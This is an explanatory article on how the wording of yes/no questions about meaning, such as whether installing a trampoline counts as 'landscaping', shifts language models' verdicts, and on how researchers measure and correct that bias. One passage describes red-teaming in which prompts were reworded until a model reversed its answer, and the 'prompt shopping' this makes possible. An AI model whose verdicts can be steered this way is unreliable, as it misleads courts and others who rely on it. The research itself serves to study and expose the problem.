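# Correcting answer bias in yes/no questions about meaning put to language models

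## How a model answers a yes/no question about meaning

Many of the questions people ask language models about the meaning of words and texts call for a yes or a no. One is whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, which arose in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a case before the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, had dug and drained a pit for a trampoline in a family's backyard, built retaining walls, topped them with a wooden cap and lowered the trampoline in. A few years later a girl fell off it and, according to her father's lawsuit, struck her face on the wood. Snell's liability policy covered injuries arising from "landscaping" but didn't define the word, and the insurer refused to defend him.

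Judge Kevin Newsom, one of the three judges on the panel, spent hours on that question. The dictionaries did not help much, since one tied landscaping to plant cover and another included reshaping the ground and adding ornaments. So he had a clerk ask ChatGPT, first in general terms ("What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?") and then directly ("Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?"). ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard, given the same two questions, said the answer to the second depended on the definition and that there was "no right or wrong answer". The court ruled against Snell without settling what "landscaping" means, because he had ticked "No" on his insurance application when it asked whether he built or erected recreational equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy.

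Newsom consulted chatbots again a few months later in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024). A robber had received a longer sentence for having "physically restrained" a cashier. He had pointed a gun at the cashier but, as far as the record shows, never touched the cashier. This time Newsom asked the models only what the phrase ordinarily means. In both opinions he presented the models as one aid alongside dictionaries and other tools, and he did not propose that their answers should be decisive.

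Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that judges should not rely on such "direct queries" at all, partly because very slight changes in a prompt can produce opposite answers. They note that judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have also used chatbots to interpret law. Outside the courts, according to the technology news site Techdirt, a man named Fox fed short grant descriptions into ChatGPT, asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and told it to begin with "Yes" or "No". Grants that ChatGPT flagged lost their funding.

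Anyone who relies on a model's yes/no answer about meaning assumes that the answer comes from the text and the case. If it comes partly from the wording of the question, users can't tell this from a single query, and someone who wants a particular answer can keep rewording the question until they get it.

These all are, or can easily be turned into, *meaning questions*, which are yes/no questions whose answer depends on how people understand a word or a text, not on any further fact. Photographs in the court record showed exactly what Snell had built, but it was still unclear whether the word applied to it.

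### The parts of a query

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) wrote up the trampoline dispute in the format they used to test 15 language models on 138 insurance scenarios. In their version, the contractor is called John and the family are the Smiths. The query has the following parts.

| Part | In the trampoline query | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | John's insurance covers claims that come from his "landscaping" work | The word at issue |
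| Scenario | John installs an in-ground trampoline; the Smiths' daughter gets hurt on it, the Smiths sue him and win, and he files a claim | The facts of the case |
| Framing | "Considering just how 'landscaping' would be understood by ordinary speakers of English" | Whose understanding counts |
| Question | "is John covered by the insurance" | What the model has to decide |
| Printed answers | "yes or no" | The permitted answer words, in a certain order |
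| Cue | "Final answer is:" | A lead-in to the answer word |

The framing is about how ordinary speakers understand the word, which could differ from the right interpretation of the contract or a judge's ruling. The question is about coverage, so the model's answer has to stand in for its answer to whether the job was landscaping.

The printed answers and the cue contain no information about John. Printing "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or asking whether John is *not* covered, would not change the facts of his case. A *question form* is one wording of the question, defined by its polarity (covered or not covered), the order of the printed answers, and their labels, which may be "yes" and "no" or the letters A and B. Purushothama and colleagues wrote nine question forms for every scenario.

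The researchers chose the cue "Final answer is:" by trial and error, because it got the models to give their answer in the first word. They concede that a judge would be unlikely to type it, but they expect their plainest form of the question to be close enough to what a judge would ask.

### Reading the answer from the first token

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. The token right after the cue should be the answer, so a researcher can skip the picking and look at the probabilities directly.

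The same answer can appear as several tokens that differ in capitalization. Purushothama and colleagues add up the probabilities of these tokens. Suppose that at the end of the trampoline query, a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.36, "yes" 0.05 and "YES" 0.01. Then p(yes) is 0.42. If "No", "no" and "NO" get 0.50, 0.07 and 0.01, p(no) is 0.58.

The *answer score* puts the two sums into one number, the natural logarithm of their ratio:

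answer score = ln( p(yes) / p(no) )

The score here is ln(0.42 / 0.58) = ln(0.724), or about −0.32. The model answers yes when the score is above zero and no when it is below, so here it answers no. A score of exactly zero would mean the two answers were equally probable.

In the example, the six tokens take up all the probability, but in practice they seldom do. The smallest Llama model in the study, in its version without instruction tuning, never gave either answer a probability above 0.29 on the plain yes/no form, so at least 42 percent of its probability went to tokens that were neither a yes nor a no. The answer score is unaffected by that remainder because it depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so 0.21 against 0.29 gives the same −0.32.

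Purushothama and colleagues use the difference between the two probabilities, which is −0.16 in the example and always has the same sign as the answer score. The logarithm is useful for corrections because it turns a constant multiplier on the odds into a constant addition to the score. If something in the wording multiplies the odds of "yes" by 1.5 whatever the case is about, every score rises by about 0.41. The trampoline case moves from −0.32 to +0.08, so its answer changes from no to yes, while a case at −2 moves to about −1.6 and stays a no. This constant leaning, called a *response bias*, can come from the answer word, the answer's position or its label, and most of the corrections try to estimate the constant and subtract it.

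Reading the answer from the model's written reply does not always work, because some replies contain no clear answer. Purushothama and colleagues compared the first-token reading with answers they had picked out of the written replies by hand, and judged the first-token reading more robust. It requires access to the token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not display.

### The verdict and the answer word

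When the question is negated, as in "is John not covered by the insurance—yes or no?", a "yes" means that John has no cover, the opposite of what it means in the positive form. Anyone who compares answers across question forms therefore has to compare the *verdicts* they express. A verdict is the conclusion about whether the case falls under the term or, in the insurance scenarios, whether the policy covers the loss.

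Suppose the model that scored −0.32 on the plain form scores −0.20 on the negated one. It answers "no" both times, but its verdict has changed, because the first "no" means that John lacks cover and the second means that he has it. Conversely, a "no" to the plain form and a "yes" to the negated form give the same verdict. Purushothama and colleagues therefore report their results as "covered" and "not covered", whatever word or letter the model used. With answer scores, the equivalent step is to reverse the sign of the negated form's score before comparing.

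*Verdict instability* means that the verdict on the same case changes when only the question form changes. The *flip rate* measures this as the share of cases whose verdict differs between two question forms. If swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" changed the verdict on 23 of 138 scenarios, the flip rate would be 17 percent. The total number of "covered" verdicts may barely change even when many individual verdicts do. If 12 of those scenarios went from covered to not covered and 11 went the other way, the total would change by one.

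Chatbots' answers also vary when the question stays the same, and this was the variation that worried Newsom. In the robbery case, he asked Claude the same question about "physically restrained" twice and got two slightly different replies. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, opening a new chat every time. The appendix to the Eleventh Circuit opinion shows that the replies differed in length, structure and examples but shared a core meaning of restraint by bodily force or some device.

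Chatbots usually pick each token with some randomness, so the same query can get different answers. A setting called *temperature* controls this randomness. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each token with the probability the model assigns it. The model with p(yes) at 0.42 would then answer "yes" in about 42 of 100 runs of the same query and "no" in the rest, but its answer score would be −0.32 in every run. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the most probable token, so the answer would be "no" practically every time.

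Newsom came to think the variation counted in the models' favour, because ordinary people would not define a phrase in identical words either. That may be fair for definitions, but all thirty of his queries had the same wording, so they don't show how the answers depend on the form of the question. His earlier suggestion in the Eleventh Circuit's trampoline case, that a researcher might repeat a question many times and note how often the model agrees, has the same limit. Enough repetitions give a good estimate of p(yes) for that one question form, but even a very steady estimate can cross one half when the order of the printed answers is swapped. Newsom also advised users to try different prompts and report the range of results, which is the more useful precaution here.

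### Two senses of "calibration"

Several of the corrections for response bias have "calibration" in their names. Calibration in this sense is similar to zeroing a kitchen scale. If the scale shows 40 grams with nothing on it, the cook subtracts 40 grams from every reading. In machine learning, the word more commonly means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time.

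Halving every answer score a model produces moves all its probabilities towards one half. In the trampoline case, the score goes from −0.32 to −0.16, and p(no) from 0.58 to 0.54. This might make an overconfident model's probabilities more reliable, but it cannot change any answers, because no score crosses zero. Subtracting a constant from every score can change many answers, though it may leave the probabilities no more reliable than before.

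Newsom's suggestion that users ask models for "confidence" levels concerns the first meaning. Purushothama and colleagues warn against reading token probabilities that way, because they measure how likely the model is to produce a word, not how likely the word is to be right. So an answer score of −0.32 should not be read as a 58 percent chance that John lacks cover.

### Why meaning questions are harder to correct

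A record can settle a factual question, such as whether John had paid his premium by the day of the accident. Someone correcting a model can therefore collect a few hundred such questions, compare the model's answers with the records, and find that it says yes too often when the truth is no. They can then move the threshold for answering yes until wrong yeses and wrong noes balance.

Questions about meaning often have no answer key. In the trampoline case, the district court held that the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" did not include the work, and the appeals court left the point open. Newsom recalled regrading his own yard for drainage and being sure that he was landscaping. If a model answers "covered" in nine out of ten scenarios, it may have a response bias towards "yes", or it may interpret insurance terms broadly.

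A survey is the natural substitute for an answer key. The 138 scenarios come from an earlier study led by Brandon Waldon. More than 1,300 American native speakers of English judged them, about 30 people to a scenario, with "can't decide" as a third option. The majority favoured coverage in 84 of the 138 scenarios, or 61 percent, so a correction that pushed a model towards equal numbers of yes and no answers on this set would move it away from the people whose understanding it is supposed to report. The majority answer is also a poor key when competent speakers split almost evenly, because the minority have not made a mistake. Purushothama and colleagues treat ordinary interpretation as varied and partly subjective, and they compare the models with the share of people who favoured coverage.

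In one of their scenarios, a home policy covers water damage from a sudden flow out of an "internal source". A sculptor fills her upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17 percent of respondents judged her covered. GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 0.85 higher than "not covered", which works out to an answer score of at least 2.5. The score alone can't show whether GPT-4 had a very strong bias towards the word "yes" or read the policy broadly, as the 17 percent did.

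Anyone can check without an answer key whether a model gives the same verdict under "yes or no" and "no or yes". Whatever "landscaping" means, John cannot be covered under one wording and uncovered under the other, so a flip shows that the wording influenced at least one of the verdicts. However, a lack of flips does not show that the verdicts depend on meaning. A model that returned "not covered" for every scenario under every question form would have a flip rate of zero, but no one could learn anything about trampolines from its verdicts.

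## How far verdicts move when only the question form changes

The insurance study provides the fullest measurements of how unstable verdicts on meaning questions are. Purushothama and colleagues put each of the 138 scenarios to 15 models in nine question forms, producing 18,630 verdicts. Brandon Waldon's team had written the scenarios for its own survey, inventing the losses but modelling the policy terms on real contracts. The disputed terms include "accessory", "glass" and "wear and tear".

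Eight of the models are versions of Llama 3, in sizes of 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each size comes in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions. The rest are two versions each of OLMo and Gemma, one Ministral, GPT-2, and GPT-4, the only one whose parameters are not public. The researchers set the temperature to zero and took the verdicts from the first-token probabilities, so differences between two question forms cannot come from random sampling.

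### Nine ways to ask whether John is covered

Every form keeps the policy, the scenario and the phrase about ordinary speakers of English. Only the question at the end changes.

| Question form | What the model has to answer | Answer that means "covered" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Is John covered, yes or no? | yes |
| Order reversed | Is John covered, no or yes? | yes |
| Negated | Is John not covered, yes or no? | no |
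| Agree | Do you agree that "John is covered"? | yes |
| Agree with negated statement | Do you agree that "John is not covered"? | no |
| Disagree | Do you disagree that "John is covered"? | no |
| Disagree with negated statement | Do you disagree that "John is not covered"? | yes |
| Options | A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | A |
| Options swapped | A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | B |

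"Yes" means "covered" in four of these forms, and "no" means "covered" in three. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore find John covered four times and not covered three times. If it also always picked the same letter, the two lettered forms would add one verdict to each side. Its nine verdicts would then split five to four in favor of "covered", regardless of what had happened to John.

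### The same answer for almost everyone

On the plain form, where only the scenario varies, six of the 15 models gave the same answer in at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, or 92 percent. Three of them gave the same answer in all 138. Both 1-billion-parameter Llamas answered that every policyholder was covered, and the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama answered that none was. Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to a stopped clock, because a model that always gives the same answer will still sometimes be right.

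Instruction tuning did not reliably help. The base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave 80 verdicts of "covered" and 58 of "not covered", but the tuned version never answered "covered". Tuning raised Gemma's "covered" verdicts from 39 to 131. Someone who consulted only one of these models would not know that another gave the opposite answer to most of the same questions.

### Agreement across the nine forms

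For each of the 2,070 pairings of 15 models with 138 scenarios, the researchers counted how many of the nine question forms produced the more common verdict. All nine forms agreed in only nine pairings.

| | 5 to 4 | 6 to 3 | 7 to 2 | 8 to 1 | 9 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 9 | 57 | 63 | 5 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 25 | 33 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 129 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
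| All 15 models | 643 | 714 | 556 | 148 | 9 |

All nine verdicts matched in only nine of the 2,070 pairs, which is close to the eight or so expected if each verdict were an independent coin toss. The average pair had 2.9 dissenting verdicts, against 3.3 for coin tosses. A rigid habit can make unanimity just as rare, so these results don't mean that the models answer at random. The smallest tuned Llama split five to four in 129 of its 138 scenarios, as would a model that always answered "yes" to yes/no questions and always picked the same letter when the options were lettered.

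GPT-4 did much better, averaging 1.6 dissenting verdicts out of nine, and it accounts for five of the nine unanimous pairs. Ministral accounts for one, and the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama for the other three. The Llama answered "not covered" to every plain question, so its three unanimous verdicts must all be "not covered", and they give little evidence of how it read those policies.

Giving the same verdict across all nine forms is a demanding standard. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that disagreeing with a negated statement is hard for people too. The survey respondents saw only one wording, so nobody knows how often ordinary readers would contradict themselves across all nine. Still, in 2,061 of the 2,070 pairs, a user could have obtained either verdict by choosing a form from the list.

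### Which forms changed the verdict

Some question forms produced minority verdicts far more often than others. A minority verdict is one that contradicts the verdicts from most of the other forms for the same model and scenario. The last column of the table below gives the proportion of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs in which each form's verdict was in the minority.

| Question form | Minority verdicts | Share of all minority verdicts | Share of pairs |
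|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 1,256 | 21% | 61% |
| Agree with negated statement | 1,045 | 17% | 50% |
| Disagree with negated statement | 918 | 15% | 44% |
| Options | 809 | 14% | 39% |
| Agree | 501 | 8% | 24% |
| Options swapped | 493 | 8% | 24% |
| Negated | 489 | 8% | 24% |
| Order reversed | 275 | 5% | 13% |
| Plain | 188 | 3% | 9% |

The majority verdict isn't necessarily correct, and a different selection of forms would have produced different majorities. But the counts limit how often any two forms can disagree. The plain form and the reversed order gave 188 and 275 minority verdicts. Whenever the two disagree on a case, exactly one of them is in the minority. If their minority verdicts never fell on the same case, they would disagree on 188 + 275 = 463 cases, or 22 percent. If the overlap were as large as possible, they would disagree on 275 − 188 = 87, or 4 percent. So printing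 "no or yes" instead of "yes or no" changed between 4 and 22 percent of the verdicts.

The same subtraction gives at least 1,068 flips from the plain verdict, or 52 percent, for the "disagree" form, which asked whether the model disagreed that John was covered. A model would produce reversals like these if it overlooked the word "disagree" or if it answered "yes" to both questions.

The effect was large in both Llamas with 70 billion parameters. When they were asked whether they agreed with "John is not covered" instead of "John is covered", the share of "covered" verdicts shifted by 44 percentage points in the base model and 46 in the tuned one. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in these totals, so at least 60 or so of the 138 scenarios must have changed verdict in each model. On the negated statement, the tuned model's verdicts were overwhelmingly "not covered", which required answering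 "yes". This fits a tendency to agree with any statement presented.

The three most awkward forms and the "options" form together accounted for 67 percent of the minority verdicts. Purushothama and colleagues repeated the count without those four. The remaining five forms all got the same verdict in 699 of the 2,070 pairs, about a third, compared with the 6 percent expected from coin tosses. In the other two thirds, the verdicts conflicted even though the questions were fairly natural.

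It also makes the base version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama the most consistent model, with 109 unanimous scenarios on the five remaining forms against GPT-4's 92. The Llama model was consistent because it hardly distinguished between the scenarios. It is one of the models that answered "covered" for every policyholder on the plain form, so all 109 of its unanimous verdicts are "covered".

### Movements that the verdicts do not show

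A count of flips ignores how far the probabilities moved. The researchers therefore also compared each form with the plain one using the *Jensen-Shannon distance*. For each scenario they took the probabilities of "covered", "not covered" and everything else under both forms. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, the distance is

distance = √( ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M) )

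where KL(P, M) is the sum of p × log₂(p / m) over the three outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for sets with no overlap. A large distance doesn't require a flip. If "covered" moves from 0.42 to 0.58, and "not covered" makes up the rest, the verdict changes but the distance is only about 0.14. A move from 0.99 to 0.70 leaves the verdict alone and gives about 0.38.

GPT-4's verdicts moved furthest on the form that asked about disagreement with the negated statement, by an average distance of 0.56. The standard deviation was 0.30, so the form affected some scenarios much more than others. The tuned Gemma's verdicts moved furthest on the "options" form, by 0.78 on average. The standard deviation was 0.04, so the verdicts moved by about the same amount in almost every scenario.

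Gemma's shift looks uniform enough to correct by subtracting a constant. GPT-4's looks less uniform, but the distances aren't enough to establish that. A constant change in the answer score would also produce distances that vary from case to case, because it barely moves a probability that is already near 0 or 1.

### Whether the scoring creates the instability

Part of the instability reported in studies of this kind may come from how researchers extract the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) makes this case for general benchmarks. When fixed rules scored the replies, the ranking of four open models varied a great deal between prompt templates, with an average rank correlation of 0.31. When another language model graded the replies, the correlation rose to 0.92. On this account, the models had often given much the same answer in a form that the rules did not cover.

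That explanation probably accounts for only a small part of the insurance results. Purushothama and colleagues read all 1,242 replies of the base 70-billion-parameter Llama and found that the first-token method had assigned the wrong verdict in 10 of them. An error rate below 1 percent cannot produce a shift of 44 points. They checked only this model, however, and some of the errors came from the lettered forms. In six replies the model wrote out a verdict such as "Gavin is not covered" while the probabilities of the letters favoured the opposite one.

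The method also rules out reasoning before the answer, because the cue "Final answer is:" requires an immediate verdict. The researchers note that their results may therefore underestimate what the models can do, since working through a problem in steps often improves performance. Chatbots usually explain their answers, and a model might reach a steadier verdict after writing an explanation.

### Two thousand paraphrases of five disputes

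Jonathan Choi, a legal scholar, varied the wording much more freely. For *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), he took five contract scenarios that the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had used to argue that models could help courts read contracts. He had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, rewording the whole prompt, including the question and the term at issue.

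Choi measured the relative probability of each answer, which is its share of the two answers' combined probability. The relative probability of "yes" crosses one half exactly where the answer score crosses zero, so both measures give the same verdict. According to Purushothama and colleagues' summary of his results, the answers varied considerably with the prompt across models, training methods and ways of processing the output.

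A paraphrase can change what a question asks. If a rewritten prompt asks whether installing a trampoline is "yard work" instead of "landscaping", a different verdict may be correct, because the words don't mean quite the same thing. Purushothama and colleagues point out that Choi's variations sometimes change the wording substantially, whereas they tried to keep the question's content constant in their own. Some of the variation Choi measured may therefore be a proper response to a different question. To separate that from the effect of wording alone, someone would have to check which paraphrases kept the meaning, and for close questions about a word's ordinary meaning, that check is itself a judgment about meaning.

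Choi's paraphrases have the advantage of being closer to how judges would question a chatbot. Two judges looking into the same dispute will describe it in their own words, and neither is likely to ask a chatbot whether it disagrees that John is not covered. Two thousand paraphrases also show how answers vary across many wordings, which nine question forms cannot do. But they cover only five contracts, which is a weak basis for estimating a general flip rate.

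In a published reply to Choi, *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, Kieffaber et al. (2025) accept Choi's finding and agree that language models are bad judges. They recommend Arbitrus, a classifier, which is a program that sorts a case into one of a fixed set of outcomes. They ran a small version of Choi's test on it and report perfect consistency across all the prompt variants. They also built Arbitrus, so the result needs confirmation from someone with no stake in it.

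Kieffaber et al. go further and call Choi's test the defining one for anyone who wants to judge. But a judge that always gave the same verdict, whatever the facts, would pass it. A useful test would also change facts that should matter and check that the verdict changes accordingly.

### Rewording a question to get the opposite answer

Waldon and colleagues took the most adversarial approach, *red-teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. They made small changes to the two queries Judge Newsom had used, about "landscaping" and "physically restrained", until a model gave the opposite judgment on each.

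Two cases with hand-picked changes cannot yield a flip rate, because the researchers were looking for failures and would have discarded wordings that left the answer unchanged. The cases do show that a motivated lawyer could search for a wording that produces the desired answer, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". They fixed their own nine question forms in advance and applied them all to every scenario, so their results show that wording can change the answer even when no one chose it for that purpose.

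For a court, the two kinds of evidence are relevant to different concerns. If the user is neutral, the concern is how often an innocent choice of words decides the model's verdict. In a dispute, where each side may submit its own query, it may be a problem if a side can easily find even one wording that produces the answer it wants.

### Different answers to an identical prompt

Some variation remains even when the wording doesn't change. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew 500 questions from US federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. The researchers prompted the tested models to think step by step, then asked in a follow-up which party should prevail.

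Three commercial models each received every question 20 times, word for word, at a temperature of zero. A model counted as unstable on a question if any of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 | 50.4% |

These shares differ from the flip rates for the question forms because they count a question as unstable even if 19 answers favor one party and only one favors the other. Two runs picked at random would disagree on such a question only about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 42 percent for a question split 14 to 6. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions with only one or two stray answers, so the chance that two single runs conflict is well below the figures in the table.

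Setting the temperature to zero is supposed to remove randomness, but it doesn't, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme can only suggest why because the models are proprietary. Computers round the results of long sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Different servers may also handle the same request slightly differently. These tiny differences can matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In a long written analysis, one changed word early on can change the rest of the argument.

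A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory replies found no unsound analysis on either side. The models had weighed the same arguments differently from one run to the next. The unstable questions were also largely specific to each model. Of the 500 questions, 24 were unstable for all three models, compared with about 12 expected if instability were independent across models.

These questions are about who should win a case, and few of them necessarily depend on what a word means, so the percentages don't carry over to questions about meaning. The study is more useful as a warning about method. Someone who asks a chatbot two question forms once each and gets opposite verdicts can't attribute the difference to the wording without first repeating each form several times. Purushothama and colleagues largely avoided this problem by reading the probabilities of a single token.

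### What newer models might do

None of these figures comes from a current frontier system. Purushothama and colleagues presented the final version of their paper in June 2026, but every model in it dates from before 2025, and 12 of the 15 have 8 billion parameters or fewer. They chose base and lightly tuned models because judges and scholars had argued that training on large amounts of text would equip a model to report ordinary meaning. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's three models date from 2024. In a 2026 follow-up to the insurance study, Petersen and colleagues found GPT-5 relatively robust to changes in wording when it reasoned before answering.

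Arbel and Hoffman (2026), the two law professors whose scenarios Choi had borrowed, provide further evidence on newer models in *Generative Gap Filling*. They were answering critics such as Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), who argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers and that no experiment could show whether a model's legal interpretation was correct. To have a known answer to check against, Arbel and Hoffman hid a clause in a real contract and asked the models what it had provided. They gave three such contracts to six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, and ran each model 20 times with the answer options in random order.

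The models picked the right option 88 percent of the time. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other terms so that the contract favoured the other side, the predictions changed with the text, which would not happen if the models always gave the same answer. However, the test concerns what the parties wrote, not how ordinary speakers understand a word, and shuffling the four options does not change the question's wording or polarity. Arbel and Hoffman have also advocated this use of language models for some years.

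One of Arbel and Hoffman's contracts shows that models can answer consistently and still be wrong. A bottle maker had produced 110,000 extra bottles based on a tea company's forecast, and the hidden clause allowed it to charge either the current price or the cost of materials and storage. In 84 runs, the models correctly predicted that the bottle maker could demand payment. When they were then asked how much it could charge, they chose the original contract price in 81 of those runs and another wrong answer in the other three. Arbel and Hoffman suspect that the models relied too heavily on the price list in the contract's first section.

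## The separate biases inside one yes/no answer

When the insurance researchers asked whether John was *not* covered, many of the models' verdicts changed. Reversing a question changes three things at once, so this result alone doesn't show that those models lean towards the word "yes" or the word "no".

In "is John covered, yes or no?", the verdict "covered" goes with the word "yes", the answer printed first, and agreement with what the question proposes. In "is John not covered, yes or no?", the same verdict goes with the word "no", the answer printed last, and disagreement. If the verdict changes between the two questions, the reason may be a preference for a word, for a position, or for agreeing or disagreeing, because the model expresses all three in a single token. Printing the answers in both orders can cancel a preference for a position, but not a preference for a word.

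Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes by varying each one independently. The questions were about moral dilemmas, but the method works for any pair of opposite questions, so the trampoline example can illustrate it.

### Flip pairs

The method's basic unit is the *flip pair*, two questions about the same case that differ in one feature of their form. Take the plain and the negated question about John. Let p(+) be the probability of the verdict "covered" when "yes" expresses it, and p(−) the probability of that same verdict when "no" expresses it. Huang computes two numbers from them:

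z = p(+) + p(−) − 1

b = p(+) − p(−)

The first, z, estimates the model's *stance*, or how far it favours "covered" after the pull towards an answer cancels out. The second, b, estimates that pull after the stance cancels out. Both run from −1 to +1. A model whose answers to both questions imply that John is covered has z = 1 and b = 0, while one that always answers "yes" has z = 0 and b = 1.

The model in the first section's example had an answer score of −0.32 on the plain question and −0.20 on the negated one. The probability of "covered" is therefore 0.42 on the plain form and 0.55 on the negated form, so z is −0.03 and b is −0.13. The model shows almost no preference between the two verdicts about John, and a mild bias towards answering "no" decides its verdict on each form.

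Averaged over the two questions, the share of "yes" answers is (1 + b) / 2. Someone who treats the two questions as opposites says yes to one and no to the other, so the share should be 50 percent, but here it is 43.5 percent.

### Crossing polarity with printed order

This b still combines the effect of the word with the effect of its position, since "no" was printed last both times. To separate them, Huang asks both questions again with the answers in reverse order.

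| Question | Answer that means "covered" | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | yes | first |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | yes | last |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | no | last |
| Is John not covered, no or yes? | no | first |

Each combination of word and position now carries the verdict "covered" exactly once. With "yes or no", a pull towards the word "yes" and a pull towards the first position add up. With "no or yes", they work against each other. If b₁ is the result for the two "yes or no" questions and b₂ the result for the two "no or yes" questions, then

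answer-word pull = ½ (b₁ + b₂)

position pull = ½ (b₁ − b₂)

Suppose the prompt lists the answers as "no or yes", and the trampoline model gives "covered" a probability of 0.52 on the plain question and 0.49 on the negated one. Then b₂ is +0.03. With b₁ at −0.13, the answer-word pull is −0.05 and the position pull is −0.08. A negative position pull means a preference for the answer printed last, so the position of "no" contributed more to the original effect than the word itself.

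The nine question forms in the insurance study include only the first three of these four questions, so they can't provide this split. The lettered forms also can't separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position, because option A always comes first.

### Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels

The answer-word pull still mixes two biases, because answering "yes" means both picking a particular word and affirming what the question proposes. Rearranging "yes" and "no" cannot separate the two, so Huang had the models answer with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. The labels' meanings can also be swapped, and either label can be printed first. Two polarities, two assignments and two orders make eight forms of each question.

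Averaging over the eight forms in different ways isolates a pull towards the letter A, a pull towards the first position, and any tendency to affirm that remains when letter and position are balanced. Huang calls this remaining tendency *verdict attachment*. It is a leaning towards affirming (or, if negative, denying) whatever the question proposes. This differs from a leaning towards "covered", because in half the forms an affirmative answer means that John is not covered. A model that consistently answers that John is covered affirms the four positive questions and denies the four negated ones, so its verdict attachment is zero.

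Huang repeated the crossing with other labels, including 1 and 2, plus and minus signs, and the Chinese words for yes and no. A bias that persists across all of these is very unlikely to come from a preference for one letter.

### Two models with opposite problems

The study covers 20 moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying, redistribution and sacrificing some people to save others. In each, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good. The main questions ask whether the model approves or opposes that course, so p(+) and p(−) are the probabilities of endorsing it. Huang tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Huang made 1.35 million calls at a temperature of 1 and estimated the probabilities from how often each answer came back. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas, because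 some models refused to answer the other two.

The table shows a selection. "Flip contrast" is b for the ordinary "yes or no" order, the only value a tester would see after reversing the question once. It equals the answer-word pull plus the position pull, apart from rounding.

| Configuration | Flip contrast | Answer-word pull | Position pull | Verdict attachment (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
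| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, thinking off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low effort | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5's contrast of −0.91 means it answered "yes" to only about 5 percent of the questions when the prompt printed "yes or no", whether they asked about approving or opposing. With "no or yes", the share works out at about 26 percent. Most of the bias is towards the word "no", and the rest is towards whichever option is printed last. Verdict attachment is close to zero. These figures are less reliable than the others in the table because many of Sonnet 4.5's replies could not be scored. Only 43 percent of its planned sets of matching yes/no questions were complete, and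 its A/B results cover 11 dilemmas.

GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased by the same test. It answered "yes" 46 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent of a consistent respondent. But with the letters A and B, it gave the affirmative answer about 71 percent of the time. Someone who checked both models by reversing the question would rank Sonnet 4.5 among the worst and Luna among the best, and would not see that Luna's answers depended on the form of the answer.

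Haiku 4.5 has two biases of nearly equal strength, one towards "no" and one towards whichever answer the prompt lists last. They add up when the prompt lists "yes or no" and almost cancel when it lists "no or yes". Huang also tested Haiku on pairs of questions taken or adapted from a study of moral dilemmas by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025). The questions in each pair propose different courses of action, so Haiku should give them opposite answers. It did so in 6 percent of cases with "yes or no" and 67 percent with "no or yes".

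All 23 configurations had at least one pull that differed measurably from zero. With a stricter correction for the number of comparisons and pulls below 0.05 excluded, 20 still had at least one.

### How far to trust verdict attachment

Verdict attachment is the most surprising of these results and also the most fragile. Luna showed it with every set of labels Huang tried, at every reasoning setting, with values between +0.16 and +0.42. Sonnet 5 showed it with letters (+0.26) and numbers (+0.25), but not with plus and minus signs (−0.10).

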